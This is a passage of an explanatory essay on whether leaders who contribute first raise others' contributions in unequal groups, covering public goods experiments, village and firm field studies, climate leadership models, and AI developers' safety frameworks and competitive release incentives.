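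People may judge contributions by the standard that costs them less. Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, found that participants put more weight on the amount given when they were rich and on the share given when they were poor. If that is common, a poor leader will struggle to get large contributions from rich followers, who can match the leader's amount at little cost to themselves.

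Nockur and colleagues isolated the followers' response by fixing what the leader gave, but a real leader may not give everything. When nobody leads, rich members tend to give a smaller share of their endowments than poor ones. In *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings*, members with high endowments gave 20.6% to a public good that benefited everybody, while members with low endowments gave 25.5%. The evidence for that difference is modest (*p* = 0.08). The gap was wider, and the evidence for it much stronger, for a second public good that benefited only a member's own local group. Members with high endowments gave 12.2% to that good, and members with low endowments gave 20.4%.

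With endowments of 80 and 20, the first pair of percentages works out to about 16.5 tokens from the rich member and 5.1 from the poor one. A rich leader who gave at the usual rate would therefore set an example that looks generous in tokens but slightly stingy as a share of the endowment.

Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2013), in *Normative Conflict and Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, asked which order of giving works best when rich and poor members disagree about what contribution is fair. Their model predicts that asking the rich first raises the most money and narrows the wealth gap the most. In their experiment, contributions were higher when the rich went first.

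Yu and Kocher, however, say the same experiment found no positive effect of a leader when one member leads throughout. Both statements could be true if asking the rich first raises more than asking the poor first, but no more than letting everyone choose simultaneously. In that case, the experiment would help a fund-raiser who has to approach people one at a time, but it would not show that a group gains by having a rich leader.

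The opening example shows why a rich leader's advantage isn't obvious. If poor followers match the share, each token from the rich leader brings in a quarter of a token from each of the three. Their contributions return 0.3 tokens to the leader, who has lost 0.6 by giving. A poor leader gets more back, because the other two poor members would match each token in full by either standard. Their contributions return 0.8 tokens, and anything the rich member gives adds to that.

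A poor leader has only 20 tokens, so if everyone matches that amount, the total is 80. A rich leader who gave all 80 tokens could bring the total to 140. Everyone would then earn 56, which is more than a poor member's original 20 but less than the leader's original 80. A rich leader can therefore raise the total further than a poor one, but has less reason to try.

### Leaders who gain more from the public good

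A leader can also have the same income as everyone else but gain more from each token. Yu and Kocher studied this with 236 people in Munich, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Everyone received 20 tokens per round and knew that each token given paid 0.8 to the two high-benefit members and 0.4 to the two low-benefit members.

In some groups, the computer picked one of the high-benefit members to lead in each round. In others it picked one of the low-benefit members, and in a third set anyone could volunteer.

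| Who led | Groups | Average gift per member | Share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 7.2 | 36% |
| Appointed high-benefit member | 11 | 9.2 | 46% |
| Appointed low-benefit member | 12 | 8.2 | 41% |
| A volunteer, if there was one | 24 | 8.4 | 42% |

Average contributions did not differ significantly between any type of group that could have a leader and groups without one, although contributions fell more slowly over the ten rounds when a leader was appointed. Yu and Kocher conclude that leading by example has a limited effect when benefits are unequal.

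That may be too pessimistic. Contributions were about 10 and 5 percentage points higher with appointed leaders, compared with about 13 points in the pooled experiments among mostly equal groups, or 9 without the Hamburg study. Yu and Kocher calculate that they would have needed 63 groups in each version to reliably detect the difference between high-benefit leaders and no leader, but they had only 11 and 12. Their averages are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the one among equals.

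The followers' responses are more informative than the averages. The two norms, equal contributions and equal earnings, are far apart in this game. If all four members give everything, the high-benefit members earn 64 each and the low-benefit members 32. To make earnings equal, the high-benefit members have to give nine times as much as the others. If they give 20 each and the low-benefit members give about 2.2 each, everyone earns about 35.6.

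Low-benefit members therefore earn slightly more when earnings are equal than when everyone contributes everything, while high-benefit members earn far less. The group's combined earnings fall from 192 to 142, so a low-benefit member who insists on equal earnings, even sincerely, can reduce the total by about a quarter.

When a high-benefit member was appointed to lead, the other high-benefit member gave 13% less than the leader, while the low-benefit members gave 55% less. For each extra token the leader gave, the high-benefit follower gave about 0.6 tokens more and each low-benefit follower gave about 0.15 more.

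When a low-benefit member was appointed to lead, high-benefit followers contributed barely more than the leader did. In groups without a leader, high-benefit members contributed almost two and a half times as much as low-benefit members. The high-benefit followers seem to have taken the leader's modest contribution as a sign of what was expected of them. Each extra token from a low-benefit leader was associated with about 0.28 more tokens from each low-benefit follower and a similar increase from each high-benefit follower.

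Yu and Kocher interpret this as a self-serving choice of norm. In their view, low-benefit followers aim for equal earnings when the leader gains more than they do, and high-benefit followers aim for equal contributions when the leader gains less. The high-benefit followers' behaviour supports this reading quite well, because they could easily have afforded to give more than a low-benefit leader. The low-benefit followers' behaviour is weaker evidence, because giving cost them three times as much and they would probably have given less anyway.

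Followers whose benefits differed from the leader's gave mainly according to what they expected the other member of their type to give. The leader changed that expectation only slightly. In the river example, a bakery that saw the refinery pay might still decide mostly by what it expected the boatyard to do.

These responses explain why leading paid for some members and not for others. An extra token from a high-benefit leader cost that leader 0.2 and went with about 0.9 tokens from the three followers, which were worth 0.72 to the leader. An extra token from a low-benefit leader cost 0.6 and went with roughly 0.84 tokens, which were worth only about 0.34. (Leaders who expected more from their followers also gave more, so the true responses may be smaller.)

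### Volunteers in unequal groups

In the groups that relied on volunteers, somebody came forward in 74% of rounds. Members gave about 9.7 tokens on average when there was a volunteer, significantly more than the 7.2 in groups where nobody could lead. In rounds without a volunteer, they gave only 4.6. Most of the benefit of having volunteers disappeared in those rounds. A group in which nobody steps forward may just be uncooperative, but seeing that nobody was willing to start may also have discouraged its members.

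High-benefit members volunteered 39% of the time and low-benefit members 23%. The rate among low-benefit members started at a third and then fell, perhaps because of their earnings.

| Average earnings per round | When leading | When following | When nobody led |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-benefit member | 34.8 | 40.4 | 28.4 |
| Low-benefit member | 23.4 | 29.6 | 24.5 |

Low-benefit members earned no more by leading than when nobody led. High-benefit members earned more by leading than when nobody led, but they earned the most when someone else led. This put them in much the same position as the rich donors in Andreoni's waiting game.

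Low-benefit volunteers set the most generous examples, giving significantly more than low-benefit leaders whom the computer had appointed. In the first five rounds, groups with volunteers of both types gave 12.5 tokens per member when a low-benefit volunteer led and 10.2 when a high-benefit volunteer led. In the last five rounds, this difference had almost disappeared.

Followers didn't match this generosity. Low-benefit followers gave 25% less than an appointed low-benefit leader and 52% less than one who had volunteered. High-benefit followers gave slightly more than the appointed leaders and significantly less than the volunteers. In Rivas and Sutter's groups of equals, by contrast, followers kept pace with the volunteers' larger gifts. Yu and Kocher suggest that followers use inequality as an excuse to let a willing leader bear the cost.

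Other evidence on who should lead is mixed. Yu and Kocher cite a similar experiment by Ananyev, who also found that leaders failed to raise cooperation when benefits were unequal. Ananyev let the members vote on which type should lead, and most chose a high-benefit member. Yu and Kocher also cite three experiments in which members differed in the cost or productivity of their contributions. Those groups gave more when low-cost or high-productivity members went first. Low cost and high benefit both make giving easier for the leader, but they affect the others differently. A member who benefits more from a shared project ends up richer when everyone contributes, which may make the others less willing to do so.

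### Does the example have to cost the leader anything?

If the refinery's return on each token were 1.2 instead of 0.8, it would make money by giving, whatever its neighbours did. Its gift would therefore not show that it was willing to lose money for anyone else's benefit.

Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?*, compared two kinds of team in which one member, the leader, had a stronger incentive to contribute than the others. Contributing still cost the leader something in one kind of team, but paid for itself in the other. The other members responded more strongly to the leader when the leader's contribution was a sacrifice.

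Yu and Kocher cite two further experiments with similar results, one by Cappelen and co-authors and one by van der Heijden and co-authors. Leaders had little influence on followers when the leaders were highly paid for leading or when setting a good example cost them nothing.

In Hermalin's theory, followers treat a leader's sacrifice as evidence of what the project is worth. In the experiment by Glöckner and colleagues, they seem to respond to what it shows about the leader, repaying one who has given something up for them and feeling less obligation towards one who hasn't.

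A leader who gives a lot can benefit the group even if the example influences nobody. Suppose a leader with a return of 1.2 gives all 20 tokens and the three followers give 4 each, for a total of 32. If a leader with a return of 0.8 gives 10 tokens and inspires the followers to give 6 each, the total is only 28. A group choosing its leader would need to consider how much that person would give as well as how many others would follow.

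It is less clear that a larger sacrifice by the leader moves followers more than a small one. In Yu and Kocher's groups, a low-benefit leader gave up three times as much on each token as a high-benefit leader. Yet an extra token from either type of appointed leader went with a similar increase from the three followers combined, a little over 0.8 tokens in one case and about 0.9 in the other. Followers may care whether the leader loses by giving without closely tracking how much. The comparison is rough, though, because the two types of leader had different followers with different returns.

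### Whose project does the group choose?

In the games so far, the group has one project and members decide only how much to give. A rich member may also influence which project the others support. Suppose the refinery wants a flood wall, the boatyard wants to dredge the river and the bakery wants a bridge, and each project fails unless most of the available money goes to it. Each firm would rather fund another firm's project than waste money on its own.

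Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, tested a game of this kind with 240 participants from Venice. In one version, the four members of each group had 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens per round. A project needed 132 of the group's 220 tokens to succeed. Each member had a different favourite project, which paid that member a bonus of 39 points if it succeeded, while another member's favourite paid 27. Participants almost entirely ignored four other, inferior projects. Group members all chose at the same time, so there was no leader.

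Groups funded a project in 57% of rounds, and about 96% of the funded projects were the richest member's favourite. The rich member had no way to persuade the others, and the projects were equally good for the group as a whole. The others seem to have supported the richest member's favourite because they expected everyone else to do the same, which would make it what economists call a focal point.

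Already in the first round, before anyone had seen what the richest member would give, the other three members together put an average of 42 tokens into the richest member's favourite project and between 8 and 23 into each of their own favourites. Once a group had succeeded with one project, it usually stayed with it. Across all four versions of the experiment, 49 of the 60 groups funded the same project every time they succeeded, two switched, and nine never funded any project.

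Having a rich member may even have helped the groups agree. Groups succeeded in only 34% of rounds when members had different favourites but equal endowments, and in 50% when everyone had the same endowment and no favourites. But each version had only 15 groups, so these success rates are imprecise.

The poorer members gave up their own favourites, but the richest paid more of the cost.

| Member's endowment | Given to richest member's favourite | Given to all members' favourites | As a share of endowment |
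|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 16.6 | 19.5 | 57% |
| 48 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 51% |
| 62 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 65% |
| 76 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 66% |

Corazzini and colleagues describe cost sharing in successful groups as highly progressive, meaning that richer members paid disproportionately more. Averaged over all rounds, including failures, the richest member gave more than two and a half times as many tokens as the poorest. The difference is much smaller as a share of endowment. The richest gave 66% and the poorest 57%, while the second-poorest gave the smallest share.

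### When the others already agree

In the later Venice experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, one rich member moved before, after or at the same time as three poorer members, who either shared a favourite project or each had a different one. The rich member's favourite paid a bonus of 39 points to the rich member and 27 to each poorer member. The poorer members' favourites paid 21 to the rich member and 33 to each poorer member. Both sets of bonuses total 120 points, so the choice of project affected only each member's share.

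| Rounds in which the group funded each kind of project | Others share one favourite: rich member's / others' | Others have three favourites: rich member's / others' |
|---|---|---|
| All choose simultaneously | 0% / 59% | 34% / 14% |
| Rich member first | 31% / 37% | 60% / 16% |
| Rich member last | 19% / 61% | 38% / 25% |

When all four members chose at once and the three poorer ones shared a favourite, no group ever funded the rich member's project. So the rich member's wealth attracts support mainly when nothing else stands out, and a favourite shared by three members evidently stands out more.

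Corazzini and colleagues conclude that an organised majority gets the project it prefers no matter when the rich member moves, but their figures suggest that timing still matters. Going first raised the success rate of the rich member's preferred project from zero to 31%, close to the 37% for the majority's. An early gift from the refinery might win support for its wall even if the boatyard and the bakery both wanted the river dredged.

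How much a rich leader gave also depended on whether the poorer members favoured the same project. When the poorer members had three different favourites, the rich leader gave 80% of their tokens to a successful project and each of the others gave 64%. When the poorer members shared a favourite, the rich leader gave 66% and the others gave 76%, though the leader still gave more tokens (50 compared with 36). By the equal-shares standard, the rich leader gave too little when the poorer members agreed and too much when they did not.

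Average earnings per round show more clearly for divided groups than for united ones whether the richest member should contribute early or late. If nobody had contributed, the rich member would have earned 152 points and each of the others 96.

| Average earnings per round: rich member / each of the others | Others share one favourite | Others have three favourites |
|---|---|---|
| All choose simultaneously | 177 / 143 | 145 / 127 |
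| Rich member first | 195 / 169 | 186 / 177 |
| Rich member last | 196 / 170 | 181 / 154 |

If the others are divided, everyone does best when the rich member leads. The poorer members then earn 23 points more than when the rich member goes last, and the rich member earns 5 more. In simultaneous play, the rich member earned slightly less than they would have by keeping everything, because so many contributions went to projects that failed. Projects succeeded more often with a rich leader than in simultaneous play, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009).

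If the others already agree, the rich member can move first or last with almost the same effect on everyone's earnings. Corazzini and colleagues advise the rich member to wait in this case because groups succeeded slightly more often when that member moved last, but even the improvement over simultaneous play is only suggestive (*p* = 0.058). The advice to lead a divided group has firmer support.

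### Which findings have been repeated?

The best-supported finding is that followers in unequal groups respond to a leader's gift but interpret it in ways that favour themselves. In Nockur and colleagues' experiment, rich followers gave a smaller share after a poor leader's gift. In Yu and Kocher's, followers who stood to gain more gave hardly more than a leader who stood to gain less. At least three experiments suggest that an example has less influence if it costs the leader nothing.

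In both Venice experiments, participants supported the richest member's favourite project when the other members had no shared alternative. The two studies used almost the same game, drew participants from the same laboratory and had three researchers in common, so a test elsewhere would add considerably to the evidence.

The claim that the rich should go first because this raises the most money rests mainly on Neitzel and Sääksvuori. The evidence that leadership fails almost completely when followers don't know who is rich comes only from Levati and colleagues. The second result matters outside the laboratory, where group members often have only a vague idea of how much the leader could afford to give.

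## Do village authorities, managers and large countries bring others along?

Leaders in laboratory experiments are usually strangers picked by a computer. A village president or a manager already has some standing with the followers and will keep dealing with them, which could make the example more persuasive. Field experiments suggest that such leaders do influence others, though often by less than the headline results imply. When a country leads, other countries have, in economic theory, reasons both to do less and to do more, and the net effect is uncertain.

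### A village president gives first

Small rural communities in Bolivia elect a president by majority vote at a public meeting. The unpaid president asks the municipality for funds, organises collective work and deals with outsiders. Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested whether these presidents could raise contributions by giving first.

In 2011 they held meetings in 52 communities, which had 27 households on average. Between 9 and 12 people took part in each meeting. Participants earned 35 bolivianos for answering a questionnaire and could give some of it towards environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book. They also received 10 bolivianos for attending, so someone who gave nothing took home about $6.50, a day's wage for farm work.

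Each meeting split into two groups, and Jack and Recalde randomly assigned every community two of three arrangements. Either everyone gave privately, a randomly chosen villager announced a gift before the rest gave, or the president announced a gift first. The others always gave behind a cardboard screen, so the president could not reward or punish them afterwards. This separates the effect of the president's example from the effect of the president's everyday power.

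| Average gift, in bolivianos | Nobody leads | Random villager leads | President leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 10.6 | 14.3 |
| Everyone else | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| All participants | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

After adjusting for differences between participants and communities, Jack and Recalde estimate that a president who led raised the group's total by about 9 bolivianos, or roughly 20%, which is nearly enough for one extra book. The evidence for this effect is modest (*p* < 0.10). A randomly chosen villager who led made no difference to the total.

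In the unadjusted averages, presidents' own larger gifts account for about 95% of the increase, because the other villagers gave about the same amount with or without a president leading. Contrary to Varian's prediction, presidents gave more when they went first. They may have hoped to influence their neighbours or wanted to look generous, but the experiment can't separate these motives. Generosity alone is a less likely explanation, because presidents who gave privately gave about as much as anyone else, although there were only eight of them.

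Although the average did not change, followers responded to the size of the president's gift. When nobody led, 38% of participants gave at least 10 bolivianos. That share was about 15 percentage points higher if the president had given at least 10, and about 18 points lower if the president had given less. A small gift from the president therefore seems to have reduced giving by others. Followers responded to randomly chosen villagers in the same direction but less strongly, and this difference could be due to chance.

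Followers may have responded to the president's gift because they thought the president knew something about the books. To test this, Jack and Recalde let every leader and about half of the other participants inspect the books beforehand. Followers who hadn't seen the books responded more strongly to the gift, as Hermalin's theory would suggest. But a large gift also influenced those who had seen them, so information was probably only part of the reason. These followers could still have learned something from the gift if they thought the president was a better judge of schoolbooks.

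The evidence is less clear on whether the office itself matters. Presidents differed from other villagers in several ways, including education, wealth, gender and attendance at meetings. Randomly chosen leaders who resembled a typical president had about as much influence as presidents with similar characteristics, even after Jack and Recalde controlled for the size of the gift. So at least some of a president's influence seems to come from being the sort of person the village elects. But because leaders chose their own gifts, Jack and Recalde could not fully separate the effects of office, personal characteristics and generosity.

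### An example from the boss

Managers deal with their employees every day, which gives both sides reasons to cooperate that are absent from a one-off game. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Managerial Behavior*, studied 320 small Vietnamese firms with a median of seven employees. The managers first played a linear public goods game among themselves in groups of three. Each had 50 points, and each point contributed returned two thirds of a point to every member. In the following months, 1,712 employees played the same game, most of them after seeing what a manager had contributed.

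The managers' points never went into the employees' common fund, so employees could not free ride on them. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an example without the crowding out that a contribution to the fund can cause.

| What employees saw | Extra points they gave for each extra point from the manager |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| Their own manager's choice, without being told whose it was | 0.73 |
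| Their own manager's choice, identified as such | 0.60 |
| The choice of a manager at another firm | 0.43 |

The 0.25 comes from firms where employees saw no example. Nguyen and Kim treat it as a sign of the manager's influence, but it more likely arises because generous managers tend to work with generous employees. The rise from 0.25 to 0.60 or 0.73 is better evidence that examples matter.

Employees responded slightly more when they didn't know that the choice was their own manager's (*p* = 0.045). Nguyen and Kim suggest that a manager who gives under their own name may seem to be showing off. Managers gave 3 to 4 points more when their own employees would see the choice, whether or not the employees would know who had made it. They did not give significantly more when the employees of another firm would see it.

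Nguyen and Kim also conclude that employees follow their own manager more than a stranger. This is doubtful, because employees who saw their own manager's choice weren't told whose it was, and they received almost the same description as those who saw a stranger's. Loyalty therefore can't explain the difference. The comparison may also be uneven, because subtracting 0.25 makes sense where employees resemble their own manager, but they had no particular reason to resemble a stranger.

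The claims about the firms' later performance are weaker still. A year later, Nguyen and Kim compared 284 firms in which the same managers and employees were still working together. Where employees had seen their own manager's choice, a more generous choice was associated with a more cooperative culture and higher sales and profits per employee. This association was stronger than in firms where employees had seen nothing.

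But the study didn't assign how generous managers were, and generous managers may run their firms differently. The relationship was also strongest in firms whose employees never learned that the example was their own manager's, so they had little reason to think better of that manager. (The managers did know, and being asked to set an example may have changed how they behaved at work.) The size of the effect is hard to believe too. If the sales figures are in thousands of dollars, as in the study's baseline comparison, one extra point in the game, worth about 15 cents, went with roughly 15% more sales per employee. Nguyen and Kim calculate the uncertainty by grouping firms by industry, but the firms fall into only three broad industries, too few for this method to be reliable.

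### When one country cuts emissions first

No government can order other countries to cut their emissions, so a country that cares about the climate may hope to lead by example. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, examined what happens when one country cuts more than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Country *i* cuts its emissions by *q*ᵢ, all countries together cut *Q*, and the country's payoff is

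*B*ᵢ(*Q*) − *C*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ).

The benefit *B*ᵢ rises with the total cut, but by less and less. The cost *C*ᵢ depends only on the country's own cut, and rises faster as the cheap options run out. If others cut one more unit, country *i* changes its own cut by

*B*ᵢ″ / (*C*ᵢ″ − *B*ᵢ″),

where the two primes measure how quickly the marginal benefit or marginal cost changes. Since *B*ᵢ″ is negative and *C*ᵢ″ is positive, the result lies between −1 and 0. With two countries, the other therefore offsets part of the leader's extra cut but never all of it. In the flood-wall example, the boatyard offset everything because each course of the wall cost the same. Here, a follower that cuts less also saves less with each unit, because it gives up its most expensive measures first.

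Suppose countries A and B each receive a benefit of 30*Q* − *Q*²/2 from a total cut of *Q*. A cut of *q* costs *q*²/2 for B and four times as much for A. B then offsets half of any extra cut by A.

| Situation | A's cut | B's cut | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose simultaneously | 3.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 339 | 272 |
| A goes first out of self-interest | 1.8 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 344 | 251 |
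| A sets an example by cutting 6 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 306 | 306 |
| They negotiate, with no earlier example | 5.2 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 355 | 285 |
| They negotiate after A has committed to 6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 314 | 310 |

A self-interested leader cuts less, as in Varian's model. Hoel's leader, A, cuts more because it also cares about doing its part, and the total cut rises from 16.7 to 18. This leaves A worse off, while B is better off than if A had done nothing.

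Negotiation can make things worse. The agreement countries reach depends on how well each would do if the talks failed. The last two rows use a standard prediction that countries choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains, compared with having no agreement. Once A has committed to cutting 6, B would do fairly well without an agreement and A would do worse than if it had not committed, so B can insist on cutting less. A ends up cutting 1.6 units more than if it had set no example and B cuts 1.9 less, so the total cut is slightly smaller.

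Hoel showed that unilateral action can raise total emissions in this way, and doubted that environmental groups should press their governments into it. But this doesn't always happen in the model. In this example, if cuts were equally costly for both countries, an early cut by A would slightly raise the total cut they agreed on. If A could pay B to cut more, they would agree on a total cut of about 21.4 units with or without A's early cut, and the early cut would affect only how much A had to pay.

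### Competition and learning

Countries also compete with one another, which gives followers further reasons to emit more. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2018) reviews nine ways in which other countries may react to a leader's cut, three of which raise emissions elsewhere. Other governments may free ride. The leader's lower demand for coal and oil makes these fuels cheaper, so other countries burn more. The leader's steelworks or cement plants may also lose business to competitors in countries with laxer rules.

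When a country cuts its emissions by using less fuel, the price of fuel falls and other countries burn more, which offsets part of the cut. This offset is a smaller share of the cut for a large country, because the rest of the world uses less of the fuel. Suppose a 1% rise in the price of fuel lowers demand by 0.5% and raises supply by 1%. Under the formula that Schwerhoff and colleagues use, other countries would then offset about 29% of the cut made by a country with 20% of world emissions, but about 17% of the cut made by a country with 60%.

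The other six reactions lower emissions elsewhere. A leader may develop cheaper technology that others adopt, try out policies that others can copy, or show what cutting emissions costs. It may also signal private information, prompt others to reciprocate, or make climate policy seem normal. Schwerhoff and colleagues cite work by Bosetti and De Cian suggesting that, after an initial period, the spread of technology outweighs both free riding and the effect of cheaper fuel.

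Information about costs can help even if they turn out no lower than expected. A cautious government may avoid a deep cut because it fears a very high cost. Once a similar country has made one, the range of possible costs narrows and the risk looks smaller. But each government may wait for another to try first, as in Andreoni's waiting game.

Brandt asks when one country's emissions cut would persuade others that cutting costs little. In this model, a country can pay to find out what cutting emissions costs, but can prove what it has found only by cutting. If costs are similar everywhere, a large cut shows other countries that they could cut cheaply too, and they cut more. If costs are unrelated across countries, a country would rather seem to have high costs, because the others will then expect it to do little and will cut more themselves. It may even cut less than it otherwise would to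 convince them that its costs are high.

The country that leads may also be disappointed. If governments differ in how strongly they expect others to respond, the most optimistic one is the most likely to go first, and it has probably overestimated the response. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value.

Copeland and Taylor (2005) add in *Free trade and global warming* that trade changes incomes as well as prices. When the leader produces fewer polluting goods, countries that export such goods may become richer and want a cleaner environment. If this income effect is strong enough, they cut their emissions out of self-interest, even though they could free ride.

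Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that other countries are most likely to follow a leader that is credible, good at developing technology and policy, and similar to the big emitters. Being large has mixed effects, because free riding depends on how many tonnes of emissions the leader cuts, whereas what others learn depends more on how strict its policy is for its size. A small country with a very strict policy could therefore teach others a lot while giving them only a small emissions cut to free ride on.

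They leave open whether the positive or the negative reactions are stronger overall. Their models can't settle this because they treat the nine reactions as independent, and the review found little evidence on how large the positive ones are. The formula for countries that imitate a leader's policy also overstates the leader's influence because it counts cuts that a follower would have made anyway. It therefore shows a substantial response even when the leader has persuaded nobody.

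Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country is expected to make every new climate pledge stronger than its last. This is meant to limit free riding, since a country isn't supposed to weaken its pledge because another country has done more. But a country can still start with a weak pledge, and the agreement sets no penalty for missing one.

### Rich and poor players with a shared target

Climate damage may also rise sharply beyond some point. Countries would then have to reach a joint target, and small contributions might achieve nothing. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, using groups of six players who each started with €40. Each group had to contribute a total of €120 over ten rounds. If it fell short, everyone in the group had a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money.

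The computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In some groups it took €2 per round from every player. In others it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the poor players with €28 and the rich ones with €40. This imitates countries that inherit different amounts of wealth. From the fourth round on, the players chose their own contributions simultaneously and could see what everyone had given so far. In half of the groups they could also make non-binding pledges about what they would give.

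| Groups that reached the target | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 50% | 20% |
| With pledges | 70% | 60% |

There were only ten groups of each kind, so the difference between 50% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Still, unequal groups might struggle because poor players gain nothing on average by matching what the rich give after the third round. At that point, either kind of group still needs €84, or €14 from each of the six players. If everyone gives that much, each poor player is left with €14 and each rich player with €26. But a poor player who gives nothing more, and lets the group fail, has an even chance of keeping €28, which is also worth €14 on average.

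If everyone instead pays €20 over the whole game, the poor have to add €8 and the rich €20, and each player keeps €20. The rich then gain nothing on average, because a 50% chance of keeping €40 is also worth €20. Both sides gain from any division in between, but they have to find one without being able to bargain properly. The non-binding pledges may have helped them do so.

The groups that succeeded tended to remove the inequality during the game, and their rich players showed early on that they were willing to give more. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early redistribution from rich countries to poor ones could help avoid a climate disaster. An early gift from the rich may well have reassured the poor that they would not have to pay an equal share of the remaining cost. But the experimenters did not decide which rich players gave early, so early giving may partly reflect how cooperative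 a group already was. The rich also had seven rounds in which to respond to one another and to the poor, whereas a leader in the basic models gives once and then waits.

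## Have early safety commitments by leading AI developers raised or displaced others' efforts?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy on dangerous AI capabilities in September 2023, and other developers soon copied its outline. The most demanding part was a promise to stop training more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. Other companies made looser versions of that promise, and Anthropic withdrew its own in February 2026. It is hard to tell how much of the copying Anthropic caused, because governments were asking for similar policies at the same time.

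AI developers are rather like countries deciding whether to cut emissions. A disaster involving one company's model could hurt everyone, including its competitors, so each company benefits when the others are careful. But they also compete for customers, and being careful can take time.

### Research, delays and policies

When a developer publishes safety research or tests, a rival that would have done the same research can save the money, as in Varian's model. But a test helps only if companies run it, and a free test may lead to more testing overall. That would be closer to Hattori and Yamada's model, in which one member's work makes another's more valuable.

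A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales. If it knows more about the danger than its rivals do, they may take the sacrifice as evidence that the danger is real, as in Hermalin's model. This evidence is weaker if the withheld model may also have had ordinary commercial faults.

A developer can also publish a policy to tell others what it considers dangerous and which safeguards it considers feasible. Followers in Hermalin's model would ignore a mere statement about danger from a leader with a reason to exaggerate. Using a safeguard is more convincing, much as a country that cuts its emissions shows others what the cuts cost. When it announced its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at reasonable cost to the company.

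When an AI company delays releasing a model, its rivals may gain sales as well as safety. In Varian's and Hermalin's theoretical models, by contrast, followers benefit from the leader's contribution but don't take its customers.

### When waiting gives customers to a rival

Suppose a leading developer and a rival compete for sales worth 100. If both release their models now, or both wait to do more safety work, the leader gets 70 and the rival 30. If only the leader waits, the rival catches up and each gets 50. If only the rival waits, its sales fall to 20. Each developer's model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, or 1% if the developer does the extra safety work. A disaster would cost the rival 800, whichever model caused it.

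| | Rival's sales if it releases | Rival's sales if it waits | Sales lost by waiting | Value to the rival of its own safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader releases | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15.5 |
| Leader waits | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15.8 |

Whether the leader releases or waits, the rival does the opposite, so one of the two models goes out without the extra work and the chance of a disaster is just under 4%. By waiting, the leader gives up sales of 30 without reducing that chance.

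The rival gains more from its own safety work when the leader is careful too, because the leader's model is then less likely to cause a disaster despite that work. But the effect is tiny because the risks are so small.

This result depends on the rival being behind. If the two were equals, and a developer that released alone got 65, the rival would lose 15 in sales by waiting, whether or not the leader delayed.

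The leader can also reduce the rival's loss from waiting. If the leader publishes its tests and this halves the time the rival needs to wait, the rival loses 10 instead of 20. The rival then does the safety work, and the chance of a disaster falls to about 2%. The result is the same if customers and staff prefer careful developers and the rival would lose business worth 12 by releasing early, because waiting then leaves it only 8 worse off than releasing early.

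These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rival could match an act of restraint in one market and exploit the same act in another.

### What other companies copied

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company described the next set of safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined. It hoped to start what it calls a race to the top, in which companies compete to improve their safeguards.

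Anthropic believes this partly worked, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework appeared eight months after Anthropic's policy, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul.

At that summit, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks around the deadline.

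| Part of Anthropic's early policy | Other companies | Anthropic after February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards | Many have them, with different definitions | Keeps them in revised form |
| Filters that block help with biological weapons | Some use similar filters | Keeps them |
| Duty to pause if safeguards are not ready | Promised in general terms at Seoul, often with room for judgement | Keeps a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |

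A risk threshold doesn't commit a company to much if the company hasn't decided what to do on reaching it. In 2025, OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, "High" and "Critical". An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond at the "Critical" level, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

Developers with similar documents also differed in their safety practices. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded leading developers on safety. It gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each.

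### Clauses about careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

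Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's early policy was also partly conditional, since the company had warned that it might revise the policy if other developers were less careful.

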